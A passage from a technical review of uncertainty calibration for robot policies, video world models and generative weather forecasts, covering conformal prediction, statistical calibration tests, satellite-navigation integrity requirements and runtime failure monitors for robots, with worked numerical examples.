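Lee and Har instead keep the starting noise fixed and make four altered versions of the network by adding small random changes to some of its weights. Their score is how much the resulting movements differ from one another and from the original network's. If the demonstrations firmly determine the right movement, these changes should make little difference. Because all versions start from the same noise, a choice between left and right adds less to the score than it does when the noise varies.

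The average AUROC rose to 0.866, and the method beat sampling in all twelve groups. In the group where sampling had been no better than guessing, the method's AUROC was only 0.640. The score also depends on how strongly one alters the weights. In simulation, a strength of 0.6 worked best, but on a real robot arm the best value was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC fell to 0.40. The result is a relative score, not a probability, and a user needs some failed runs to choose the strength.

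Römer, Seeliger and colleagues instead fine-tune two copies of a policy on the same data in different random orders. They compare the velocities u₁ and u₂ that the copies predict at the same points on the way from noise to action. For ideal velocity fields, the difference between the two distributions of actions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = ∫₀¹ [τ/(1 − τ)] E‖u₁ − u₂‖² dτ.

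The weight τ/(1 − τ) is 0.11 at τ = 0.1 and 9 at τ = 0.9, so disagreement between the two copies' velocities counts most when little noise remains. If both copies have learned the same two routes around a box, their velocities match and the score is zero, however far apart the routes are.

For the three policies, the rank correlations between this disagreement and success on the ten household tasks were −0.71, −0.53 and −0.44. The study describes this as calibration, but a rank correlation shows only that the policies tend to succeed less often on tasks with more disagreement, and no disagreement score corresponds to, say, a 70% chance of success.

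Collecting new data where the score is high tests more directly whether it measures missing knowledge. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues did this on a real robot with three tasks. After 150 new demonstrations chosen mainly by disagreement, the average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative selection method. In simulation, choosing by the score also beat choosing at random for every policy. These results support the epistemic interpretation, though the two copies come from the same pretrained model and may share its errors. Römer and colleagues also warn that some scenes look simple but are hard because of how objects behave on contact.

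On the real robot, each decision took 1.53 times as long with the standard two-copy version and 1.19 times as long with a reduced version. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative for flow-based VLAs that they say adds no overhead.

### How well token probabilities predict success

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether the probabilities of a token-based VLA can predict success. They defined confidence as the average probability of the tokens the policy selects. If the seven selected tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the confidence is about 0.86. In the main tests, they measured confidence before the robot's first movement.

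Training doesn't make this number a probability of success. Zollo and Zemel tried it as a measure of confidence because a policy tends to succeed in familiar situations, where it also tends to assign high probability to its actions. They tested four VLAs on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Each of its four task suites has ten tasks, and the robot attempts each task from 50 starting positions, for 500 runs per suite. Including compressed versions of OpenVLA, they tested 22 combinations of model and suite.

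Their main measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the runs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) |success rate in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where nₘ is the number of runs in bin m and N is the total. The ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The lower figure is about as good as such a test can show. With 12 bins of about 42 runs, a perfectly calibrated model with a 90% success rate would get about 0.04 by chance under this formula.

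The table compares selected results with those of a forecaster that always states the suite's success rate, y. This forecaster's Brier score is y(1 − y). The last column is calculated from the success rates that Zollo and Zemel report.

| Model and task suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 94% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
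| OpenVLA, Object | 88% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 53% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, Object | 96% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |

The simple forecaster has the better Brier score in all 22 combinations. It has an advantage because it uses the success rate, which is known only after running the robot. Still, the comparison shows that the model's confidence before the first movement added little useful information about which runs would fail.

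OpenVLA's results on all four suites are consistent with an average confidence slightly over 90%, whether the robot succeeded in 88% of runs or only 53%. Its ECE may therefore be low on the easier suites largely because success rates there happened to be close to that confidence. Zollo and Zemel found that this kind of match explained some, but not all, of the variation in ECE. UniVLA and NORA had success rates of 96% and 97%, which left little room for overconfidence, so they probably erred in the safer direction, by being underconfident.

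Averaging the token probabilities is also a somewhat arbitrary choice. When Zollo and Zemel used the highest token probability instead, UniVLA's average ECE across the suites fell from 0.123 to 0.049, while OpenVLA's rose from 0.170 to 0.251.

### Progress, wording and corrections

For OpenVLA and one of its compressed versions, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the task, when the gap in confidence between successful and failed runs was also widest. Calibration then levelled off or got worse. The policy may still assign a high probability to its next movement after the robot has knocked over a bottle and can no longer complete its task. Zollo and Zemel measured progress by dividing the time elapsed by the eventual length of each run, which a robot can't know while it is working, so a real system would need another way to estimate progress.

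Averaging all of a run's confidence values up to the current point separated failed runs from successful ones better, but it left the lowest values much too high. Near the end of the task, runs in the lowest confidence bin almost never succeeded, although their average confidence was still high.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. Zollo and Zemel had a language model reword each instruction 20 ways without changing its meaning, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". In the three suites they examined, only 10% to 43% of the rewordings led OpenVLA to choose exactly the same first arm movement, though the differences were usually small.

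The first correction averages the confidence over the 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still follows the original. For OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, this cut the ECE from 0.088 to 0.053. The Brier score improved only from 0.150 to 0.145, still slightly worse than the 0.142 from always stating the success rate as the confidence. On the same suite, the ECE fell slightly for UniVLA and NORA and rose slightly for MolmoAct.

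The second correction, a version of Platt scaling, uses past successes and failures to convert each probability c into a new value:

g(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αc + β))).

With α = 4 and β = −2.6, for example, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.73. Zollo and Zemel fitted separate values of α and β for each of the seven numbers in an action, because the calibration error differed between them by up to a factor of two. They used 20% of the runs for fitting and the rest for testing. Separate fitting reduced the ECE by almost 20% in some cases, compared with using one formula for the overall confidence.

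All these tests were in simulation, on tasks for which developers had already fine-tuned the models. Zollo and Zemel point out that the results don't establish that the policies are safe on real robots. The results also don't show what happens to confidence in an unfamiliar kitchen, or how to get a comparable number from a flow-matching policy.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) addresses the mismatch between action and task by training a separate predictor of task success. The training penalty compares each step's estimate with the next step's, and the last estimate with the actual outcome, recorded as 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the estimate is 0.8 at one step and 0.6 at the next, training lowers the earlier one towards 0.6. The method needs recorded runs with known outcomes, including failures so that the predictor can learn to recognize them.

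### Video models that predict their own errors

A video world model predicts what a robot's camera will see if the robot carries out given actions. Developers can use it to test a movement without risking the robot or the objects around it. Because the actions are fixed in advance, the choice of action, such as going left or right, no longer adds to the spread of the predictions. Developers can also compare the predicted frames with real footage of the same actions.

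These models sometimes generate impossible events. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows a predicted video in which a green object appears in the gripper while the robot is reaching for a pot. In another, the robot picks up a carrot that wasn't there before.

Their method, C3, developed at Princeton University, adds a probe to the video model. The probe is a smaller network that receives the model's internal features and the planned actions. The video model works with a compressed version of each frame, and for each small part of it the probe estimates the probability that

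|x̂ − x*| ≤ ε,

where x̂ is the predicted value, x* the true value and ε the largest acceptable error. One version uses a fixed ε and another sorts errors into several ranges. The third takes ε as an input, so a user can ask for the probability of a small error and then of a larger one. The method converts the probabilities into a coloured map that marks the doubtful parts of the picture in red.

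Mei and colleagues train the probe with proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score. To save computation, they score errors in a single noise-removal step during training instead of generating the whole video. Training the probe doesn't alter the video model.

On 83 test recordings from DROID, a varied collection of robot-arm data, the ECE was 0.073 and the gap in the worst confidence bin was 0.174. The other dataset, Bridge, was collected with a WidowX robot arm in 24 environments. Mei and colleagues describe all three versions as well calibrated on its 110 test recordings. They report an ECE of 0.0998 and a worst-bin gap of 0.171, but these figures appear in a passage about unfamiliar scenes, and it is unclear whether they refer to those scenes or to ordinary test data. Where the probe was miscalibrated, its probabilities tended to be too low.

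Low calibration error doesn't mean the probe finds most mistakes. The rank correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for the version with a fixed ε, but only −0.17 for the version with an adjustable ε on Bridge and −0.15 on DROID. In a separate comparison, the correlation with error was −0.36 for C3 and 0.42 for the variance among several generated videos. The signs differ because C3 measures confidence and the variance measures uncertainty. Sampling was at least as informative as the probe here, though it requires generating several videos.

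Like overall coverage, the ECE can hide errors where they matter most. Suppose a frame has 1,000 parts and the probe gives each a 95% chance of being accurate. If 95% of the 980 background parts are accurate but only half of the 20 parts around the gripper are, the overall accuracy is 94.1%. The ECE is then only 0.009, although the probe is badly overconfident about the parts that show whether the robot is holding the cup.

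To test C3 in unfamiliar conditions, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 runs with a real WidowX arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five kinds of change: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects or arrangements, and things attached to the gripper, such as a towel. They had the model predict each video from the robot's actions. Under extreme lighting, it recoloured the scene to look more like its training data, and the probe marked the recoloured areas as doubtful. Mei and colleagues report only a very small drop in calibration and conclude that the estimates remain calibrated out of distribution.

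They also acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. This doesn't contradict their earlier statement, which describes 50 runs rather than a mathematical guarantee. Even within the training distribution, the guarantee assumes that training finds the best possible probe. Outside that distribution, the probe stays calibrated only if the video model's internal features change in ways the probe has learned to associate with errors.

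This evidently happened to a useful extent in the toy kitchen, but the type of robot was the same as in the training data and the setup was similar. Each run contributes many parts of frames, but errors within a run tend to occur together, so the test contains much less independent data than the number of parts suggests. Pooling the five kinds of change could also let overconfidence under new lighting cancel out underconfidence in cluttered scenes. The result is encouraging for moderate changes to a familiar setup, but it gives little reason to trust the model's probabilities with a different robot or in a real kitchen.

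## Correcting uncertainty estimates and testing them against a requirement

If past outcomes fell outside a model's intervals too often, its users can widen the intervals. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) does this for weather ensembles, but it assumes that errors follow a particular probability distribution. Conformal prediction needs no such assumption because it sets the width from a list of past errors. But it guarantees only that the intervals will contain the outcome at a chosen rate on average, so a user who needs more than that has to state a requirement and test the model against it.

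### Interval widths from past errors

Suppose the last nine temperature forecasts for a town were off by 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.4 degrees. Split conformal prediction makes an 80% interval for tomorrow by extending the forecast in both directions by the eighth-smallest error, 2.7 degrees. A forecast of 21 °C becomes an interval from 18.3 to 23.7 °C.

For n past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the method takes the error with rank

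k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. The proof, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out, relies on exchangeability: every ordering of the past and future cases is equally likely. Tomorrow's error then has the same chance of taking any of the ten places when all ten errors are sorted by size. It is among the eight smallest with a probability of 8/10, and in that case it is no larger than 2.7 degrees.

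The proof works for any model, because a poor one gets wide intervals. But guaranteeing a small miss rate takes many past errors. A 95% interval needs at least 19, and a 99.9% interval needs at least 999. With only nine past errors, a 95% interval would have to use the error ranked 10th, which doesn't exist, so the only interval with a guarantee is infinitely wide.

The guarantee is also an average over possible lists of errors. If the nine errors in a list are unusually small, the interval will be too narrow. Across many lists of nine, the true coverage of the 80% interval has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for lists of 999.

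Past and future cases are often not exchangeable. Forecast errors from a calm summer are too small to represent those in autumn storms, and errors from one version of a model may not represent those of the next. Similarly, a robot's errors on carpet may not represent its errors on wet tiles.

### Padding that follows the errors

Asch and colleagues applied an online version of the method, which keeps adjusting as outcomes arrive. It starts from the 5th and 95th percentiles of an ensemble, subtracts a padding c from the lower one and adds c to the upper one. Once the outcome is known, the rule is

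new c = old c + η(err − α),

where err is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and η is the step size. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the padding grows by 0.9 of a step after a miss and shrinks by 0.1 of a step after a hit. With a step of 0.5 degrees, a miss adds 0.45 degrees at each end and a hit removes 0.05. Nine hits cancel one miss. If the raw intervals are too wide, the padding becomes negative and narrows them.

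The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the changes. Over T forecasts, they sum to

c_end − c_start = η(number of misses − αT),

and dividing by ηT gives

miss rate = α + (c_end − c_start)/(ηT).

The padding can't grow forever, because an interval that covers every possible temperature never misses, and the padding then shrinks. It can't shrink forever either, because an empty interval always misses, and the padding then grows. The last term therefore approaches zero as T grows. This doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds however the weather or the model changes.

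The outcome of a five-day forecast is known five days later, so the padding can change several more times before it reflects that outcome. Asch and colleagues prove that the miss rate still stays within (b + τη)/(ηT) of α, where b is the range of possible values and τ is the delay. This bound is loose. If temperatures in a town span 60 degrees and the step η is 0.5 degrees, it guarantees only that the miss rate over three years of daily forecasts is below about 21%. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the interval width fluctuate more.

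In their actual runs, Asch and colleagues adjusted a percentile instead of a number of degrees. They kept a year's record of how far outcomes had fallen outside or inside the raw interval, and set the padding to that percentile of the record. A miss raised the percentile by 0.9 points and a hit lowered it by 0.1. Because the steps were in percentile points, the same step size worked in every climate.

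The tests covered near-surface temperature and 12-hour rainfall from 2022 to 2024, with a separate correction for every grid point. For GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS ENS, the corrected 90% intervals contained almost exactly 90% of outcomes on average. Coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 points after about a month. These figures are presumably averages over many places, because a month of forecasts at one place is too little data to measure coverage that precisely. The corrected intervals also met their targets at other coverage levels and at lead times from 1 to 15 days.

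Some of the largest gains were in GenCast's temperatures over the Andes and India, AIFS ENS's temperatures over central Africa and NeuralGCM's rainfall over the Sahara. In parts of Antarctica, NeuralGCM's rainfall intervals still contained the outcome too often, because the forecasts and outcomes were often all zero and the method couldn't narrow the intervals any further.

The correction improved the intervals' calibration but added no information to the forecasts, and the CRPS hardly changed. EMOS, refitted on the latest 30 days, also improved calibration but remained further from the target. Asch and colleagues concede that a more carefully tuned EMOS might do better. AIFS ENS had been trained partly on data from 2021 to 2023, so its results aren't strictly a test on unseen weather.

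### Every extreme missed at a 10% miss rate

Suppose a violent storm comes one day in ten, with rainfall far outside the interval, and the interval contains the rainfall on the other nine days. The padding grows by 0.9 of a step after each storm and shrinks by the same total over the next nine days. The miss rate is exactly 10%, which meets the guarantee, yet the interval misses every storm. The padding is also widest just after a storm, when the danger may have passed.

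The guarantee doesn't apply to days when the temperature or rainfall exceeded the 95th percentile. The correction raised average coverage on those days for all three models, but temperature coverage was still too low and rainfall coverage improved only marginally. Even a perfect forecaster's coverage would be too low on such days, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap is due to flaws in the forecasts.

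One weakness is that the method pads both ends of the interval by the same amount. If a model is too cold in heatwaves, the temperatures it misses all lie above the interval, so lowering the bottom end doesn't help. Asch and colleagues suggest correcting the two ends separately. The method also treats each place and variable separately, so, like EMOS, it can't give joint probabilities.

### Corrections that depend on the situation

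Ideally, a 90% interval would cover 90% of outcomes in each exact situation. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) cite a proof that no finite data set can guarantee this unless the interval includes every possible outcome. As a compromise, they sort situations into groups and run split conformal prediction within each group.

The test used a simulated robot that steers by accelerating across a plane. The robot's motion model predicts its next position and velocity as a four-dimensional bell curve, and the model is accurate on normal ground. On slippery ground, the same speed and command carry the robot 1.3 times as far as the model predicts.

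The method turns the view from the robot's sensor into a map of the ground just ahead, with each patch labelled by type. A neural network compresses the map to six numbers. A decision tree then uses these numbers, along with the robot's velocity and planned action, to sort past movements into groups with similar errors. Each group gets its own factor for enlarging the predicted region, calculated from movements that were not used to build the tree.

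The table gives coverage for a 90% target across four maps. The last column gives the share of 30 planning runs per map in which the robot reached all its goals without a collision.

| Correction | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% | 0–33% |
| One factor for all situations | 100% | 62–72% | 0% |
| A factor for each group | about 91% | 91–94% | 100% |

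With one factor for all situations, coverage of 100% on normal ground and about 70% on slippery ground averages 90% if a third of the movements are on slippery ground. On normal ground, the regions had 40 to 53 times the necessary volume, or about two and a half times the necessary width in each dimension.

This excess caution led to collisions. The regions were so large that every candidate plan appeared to lead to a collision, so the planner could no longer distinguish safe plans from unsafe ones, and the robot drove towards the goal. With separate factors, the robot slowed down on slippery ground.

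The robot had no calibration data from the map on which it was tested, only from the other three. When Marques and Berenson removed the information about the ground and grouped movements by velocity and action alone, the regions on normal ground were again far too large, so the correction evidently depended on the view of the ground.

The motion model's training data didn't include slippery ground, but the calibration data included similar ground from other maps. The guarantee doesn't hold on surfaces missing from the calibration data, and it doesn't account for differences within a group. If black ice looks like wet asphalt, both may get the same correction factor. The guarantee also covers only one movement of 0.05 seconds, and planning further ahead relies on an approximation. All the tests were in simulation with perfect recognition of obstacles, and some settings of the network and the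 tree produced groups with too little coverage.

Conformal methods can also correct a stated probability of staying safe. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict from recent camera images whether a small car will stay on its track. A video model predicts the next images, and a second model judges whether they look safe. The further ahead the video model predicts, the less its images resemble real ones, so past errors become a poor guide to new ones. Mao and colleagues therefore keep adapting the second model to the predicted images while the car is running, and report far fewer false positives as a result.

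### From a score to a verdict

A calibration score such as the ECE still leaves someone to decide whether 0.07 is good enough. Valentin proposes tests that return accept or reject, with a known chance of rejecting a good model. A team has to make four choices before it sees the results:

- The data model: whether forecasts come as bell curves, ensembles or bare intervals.
- The metric, such as the coverage of 95% intervals or the PIT values.
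- The hypothesis, meaning which errors count against the model and how large they may be.
- The test, which either uses a fixed set of forecasts or updates after every forecast.

Suppose a model issued 500 forecasts with 95% intervals, and 38 outcomes fell outside them. A calibrated model would have 25 misses on average, and if the misses are independent, the standard deviation is

√(500 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.9.

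The chance of 38 or more misses is about 0.8%. A one-sided test, which rejects only overconfident models, would reject a model with 34 or more misses, with a 5% risk of failing a good model, so this model fails. If it had missed only 12 times, a one-sided test would have passed it, but a two-sided test would have rejected it as too cautious.

With enough data, a test for exact calibration rejects every model, because none is perfectly calibrated. Valentin therefore allows a tolerance. If a team decides in advance that 93% coverage is acceptable, it compares the 38 misses with an expected 35, and the model passes easily.

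Checking several coverage levels at once requires a further correction. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of failing a good model, the overall risk is about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten. Valentin prefers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between stated and actual coverage across all levels. For 500 forecasts, the one-sided version allows a gap of

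√(ln 20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.055,

or 5.5 percentage points, at every level.

The table shows what these choices do to the same 38 misses.

| Test, with a 5% risk of failing a good model | Misses at which it rejects | Verdict on 38 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals only | 34 | Reject |
| 95% intervals with a 2-point tolerance | 46 | Pass |
| Ten levels, Bonferroni correction | 39 | Pass at this level |
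| All levels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 53 | Pass at this level |

Valentin favours the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test because it finds miscalibration in the middle of the range more often than the Bonferroni correction does. But a gap of 5.5 points is large for a 95% interval, since it allows the miss rate to double. If a safety decision depends on the 95% interval, testing that level on its own is better. A team that chose the test after seeing the 38 misses could pick whichever one gave the result it wanted.

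When a model fails, Valentin's remedy is to widen its intervals until it passes. If errors follow a bell curve, raising the coverage from 92.4% to 95% requires making the intervals about 10% wider. The team then needs new data for the next test, because it used the old data to decide how much to widen them.

### Monitoring after every forecast

Repeating an ordinary test every day and stopping at the first rejection would eventually fail almost any model by chance. A running test avoids this by multiplying up evidence. To check 95% intervals against the suspicion that they really cover only 90%, it starts at 1 and multiplies by

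0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947 after a hit, and 0.10/0.05 = 2 after a miss.

For a calibrated model, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.947 + 0.05 × 2 = 1, so the total does not grow on average. The chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Five misses in a row at the start would take it to 32 and set off the alarm.

The result depends on the suspected coverage, which a team has to choose without knowing the model's actual coverage. After 38 misses in 500 forecasts, the total is 3.9 if the suspected coverage is 90%, but 21.9 if it is 92.5%, which is close to what the model achieved.

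Valentin ran this monitor on a simulated robot that estimated its position with 500 weighted guesses and didn't account for its sideways drift. There were 20 runs at each of three strengths of drift. Within 500 steps, the alarm went off in 0 runs at the weakest drift, 3 at the middle one and 9 at the strongest, so it missed even the strongest drift in more than half the runs.

His weather test used a simple regression to predict the next day's high temperature at one station throughout 2016. A two-sided test on the PIT values rejected the regression because of a small bias, but it passed a one-sided test for overconfidence. The running monitor raised an alarm between day 100 and day 150, although its total later fell. Neither of the two models was a generative predictor, so the results demonstrate the tests but are not evidence about GenCast or a VLA.

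The one-sided test is designed to allow a small bias. A large bias would still cause a failure, because more outcomes would fall outside the intervals. With a bias of one standard deviation, a 95% interval covers only about 83% of outcomes.

All the fixed tests assume that misses are independent, which is rarely true of weather forecasts. If misses come in groups of four because a heatwave lasts four days, the standard deviation of the count doubles to about 9.7. The 38 misses are then only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected 25, which is weak evidence. The running monitor works better when misses are dependent, as long as each outcome is known before the next forecast. Five-day forecasts issued daily don't meet that condition because they overlap.

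### Rare conditions and the 3/n bound

Passing such a test doesn't prove that a model is calibrated, and the test is easier to pass with less data. With 20 forecasts, a one-sided test of 95% intervals rejects a model only if at least four outcomes fall outside their intervals. A model whose intervals cover 85% of outcomes would therefore pass about two times in three.

Regulators can reverse the burden of proof by requiring data that rule out an unacceptable miss rate. For example, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 7% of outcomes fall outside a model's intervals would require no more than 25 misses in 500 forecasts.

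Even a perfect record has limited force. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record doesn't rule out:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A robot that completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure has shown, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3%. If only ten of those runs were on a wet floor, the bound for wet floors is 26%. A buyer whose floors are usually dry could find the overall figure reassuring, but it is of little use to a commercial kitchen, where floors are often wet.

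Coverage is harder to verify for record-breaking weather. Showing that 90% intervals cover at least 90% of a region's record heatwaves requires 29 independent record heatwaves that all fall within their intervals. If one occurs every two years, collecting the data takes 58 years, and the developers will have replaced the model many times by then.

A weather developer can fill in some of the missing cases by running a new model on heatwaves from past decades that were held out of the training data, but the model then trains on fewer of the events that are hardest to predict. Robot developers can get missing cases more easily by simulating accidents, but these test the model only under conditions that the simulator's designers thought of.

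### The requirement for satellite navigation

Aviation has long had a numerical requirement for stated uncertainty. An aircraft descending through cloud by satellite navigation needs an estimate of its position and of how wrong that position could be. Engineers call the trustworthiness of this information "integrity" and define it with four quantities.

During the flight, the receiver calculates a protection level, which is a limit on the position error. The alert limit is the largest acceptable error for a given manoeuvre. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the crew is not allowed to use the system for that manoeuvre. Misleading information is the dangerous case, in which the actual error exceeds the protection level and no warning follows. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* gives the same definition of an out-of-tolerance error for systems that broadcast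 corrections by satellite. The time to alert is how long the system has to issue the warning.

An undated table from ESA, the European Space Agency, gives the limits for several operations.

| Operation | Time to alert | Permitted integrity failures | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, least strict | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour | 7.4 km | – |
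| Approach without vertical guidance | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour | 0.56 km | – |
| Approach with vertical guidance, APV-I | 10 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach | 40 m | 50 m |
| Approach with vertical guidance, APV-II | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach | 40 m | 20 m |

In a simplified case where vertical errors follow a bell curve, an error exceeds 5.2 standard deviations about twice in ten million cases. A standard deviation of 6 metres therefore gives a protection level of 31 metres, which allows an APV-I approach. If the standard deviation is 12 metres, the protection level rises to 62 metres. The system is then unavailable for that approach and the crew has to use another procedure, even though no one has found an actual error.

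The official service definition for EGNOS, the European system that checks and corrects GPS signals, specifies the same risk of 2 in 10 million for APV-I approaches and a warning in less than 6 seconds, according to ESA's summary. Inside GNSS reports that the 6 seconds include 5.2 for the system and 0.8 for the display in the aircraft.

By the 3/n bound, establishing such a small risk by counting failures would require 15 million approaches without misleading information. *Performance measurement of EGNOS integrity and continuity*, published in Coordinates, gives the length of an approach as 150 seconds, so this would take 71 years of continuous measurement. The article describes the risk as very difficult to quantify.

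Engineers instead combine assumptions about the separate parts. Each GPS satellite broadcasts an estimate of its own range error. Inside GNSS's *What commitments have the various constellation providers made to GNSS users* defines this estimate as one standard deviation. *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), a national regulation based on the international standard, allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour that an error exceeds 4.42 times the upper bound of the broadcast value without an alert within 10 seconds.

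An approach of 150 seconds is 1/24 of an hour, so a satellite at the permitted fault rate has a fault in about 4.2 of every 10 million approaches. If an aircraft uses ten such satellites, and any fault would mislead it, the risk is about 42 in 10 million, or 21 times the permitted 2 in 10 million. A monitor on the ground or in the receiver therefore has to catch at least 95% of the faults in time. Engineers can test whether it does by introducing faults deliberately, which takes far fewer than 15 million trials.

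The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) applies the requirement to signals combined with a receiver assumed to be free of faults, so a failure inside the receiver needs a separate safety case.

### Which assumptions learned models fail to meet

The calculation for satellites depends on a fault rate that the operator has committed to. Nobody has committed to a comparable rate for GenCast or π0.5, and it is not obvious what would count as a fault. Unlike a drifting satellite clock, which is broken, a robot policy that puts a bowl where the plate used to be is working as its developers trained it. Valentin makes the same distinction between classical systems, whose guarantees come from first principles, and learned ones, for which he considers testing the only way to support a claim of calibration.

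A satellite system also has many sources whose faults are mostly independent. If one of ten satellites disagrees with the other nine, a receiver can leave it out. Fifty samples from one network don't offer this protection. FGN's four networks or an added physics-based model offer some protection, but their errors are not fully independent either.

The time to alert assumes that someone can measure the error while the aircraft is still using the signal. EGNOS can do this because the exact positions of its ground stations are known. A forecaster must wait five days to check a five-day weather forecast in full, but can compare its first hours with new observations. Robots can check sooner, because they can compare their predicted and measured positions several times a second. It is harder to check in time whether a grasp will eventually fail.

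The largest gap is that tests of generative weather models and VLAs mostly use 90% or 95% intervals, which provide little information about errors that occur twice in ten million cases. Assuming a normal distribution would give an estimate for such rare errors, but the errors of learned models may have much heavier tails. Conformal prediction avoids that assumption, but by the rank formula it needs at least 4,999,999 exchangeable past cases to give a finite interval at that error rate.

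A user with a less strict target could still use the procedure. Suppose a building site stops its crane when gusts exceed 15 metres per second. The 95% upper limit of a calibrated gust forecast can serve as the protection level, and 15 metres per second as the alert limit. If the forecast is 11 with an upper limit of 14, lifting can go ahead, but it stops if the upper limit rises to 17, even with the forecast unchanged. The site manager would have to accept that gusts exceed the upper limit in one forecast out of twenty, and would need a wind gauge on the crane to catch those cases.

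## Detecting unfamiliar situations while a robot is running

A runtime monitor computes a score each time a robot policy chooses new actions, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Choosing what to measure is hard because the robot has to react before the outcome of the run is known. Researchers have built monitors that use the robot's observations, its sampled actions, the policy's internal features and the effect of small changes to the policy's weights. These monitors catch many failures in tests, but they also interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

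### Learning what successful runs look like

A robot can fail in too many ways to list. In tests of placing a square part on a peg, one policy dropped the part early in some runs and late in others, left it tilted on the peg, or never picked it up. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore built FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns only from successful runs and treats large departures from them as a sign of possible failure.

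The most consistent of the several scores tested runs flow matching in reverse. A flow-matching policy turns random noise into actions, whereas a separate network learns to turn observations from successful runs (camera features and the robot's own position) into random noise. The monitor feeds the current observation into this network, gets a noise vector Z, and uses its squared length ‖Z‖² as the score.

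Suppose an observation is a single number that averages 20 in successful runs, with a standard deviation of 2. An ideal network turns 22 into 1, which has a score of 1 and is ordinary noise. It turns 30 into 5, which has a score of 25 and would set off the alarm. But the network never saw 30 in training, so it may not give the ideal answer there.

The threshold changes during the run because a normal score while reaching for an object may differ from a normal score while placing it. Xu and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, using scores from additional successful runs.

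They tested the monitor on four simulated tasks and on a real robot with two Franka arms, which folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised a camera by 10 centimetres midway through a simulated run, crumpled the real towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or switched to a green towel for the spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm gets 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are based on the best of several scores in each test, whereas a user would have to choose one in advance.

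On average, the best alarms went off before a successful run would normally have finished. Computing the score takes about 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier method that samples 256 action chunks at every decision.

False alarms were the main weakness on the real robot. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold from runs in ordinary conditions and then changed the scene, most scores flagged nearly every run in some tests, including the successful ones. Setting a separate threshold for each scene helped, but this requires successful runs in the new scene, which a robot in an unfamiliar setting doesn't have. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the flagged successes were slow or jittery, so some of these alarms may have been reasonable.

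None of these tests involved a new task. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, later applied the same score to OpenVLA on simulated household tasks. The score's balanced accuracy was 66% on tasks used to prepare the monitor and 55% on held-out tasks, so it evidently reflected particular tasks more than failure in general.

### An alarm that needs two signals

Römer and colleagues (2025) designed FIPER to raise an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its sampled actions are uncertain at the same time. It requires both because either can occur in a run that succeeds.

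For the observations, FIPER uses random network distillation. It starts with a network g whose weights are random and never change. A second network f learns to copy g's output on observations from successful runs. The score is the size of the copying error,

s = ‖f(e) − g(e)‖,

where e is the policy's own numerical representation of the observation. The output of g has no meaning in itself. The error stays small where f has had practice and usually grows where it has had none. Using the policy's representation instead of the raw image filters out details, such as camera noise, that have little influence on the robot's actions.

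FIPER scores the actions by the entropy of the sampled chunks. It adds up both scores over a window of recent decisions so that a single odd camera image doesn't stop the robot.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, with a separate policy for each. They changed block sizes, moved targets, and varied the starting positions of a rope and a chair. The table gives alarm times as fractions of the longest run allowed, averaged over the failures that FIPER caught.

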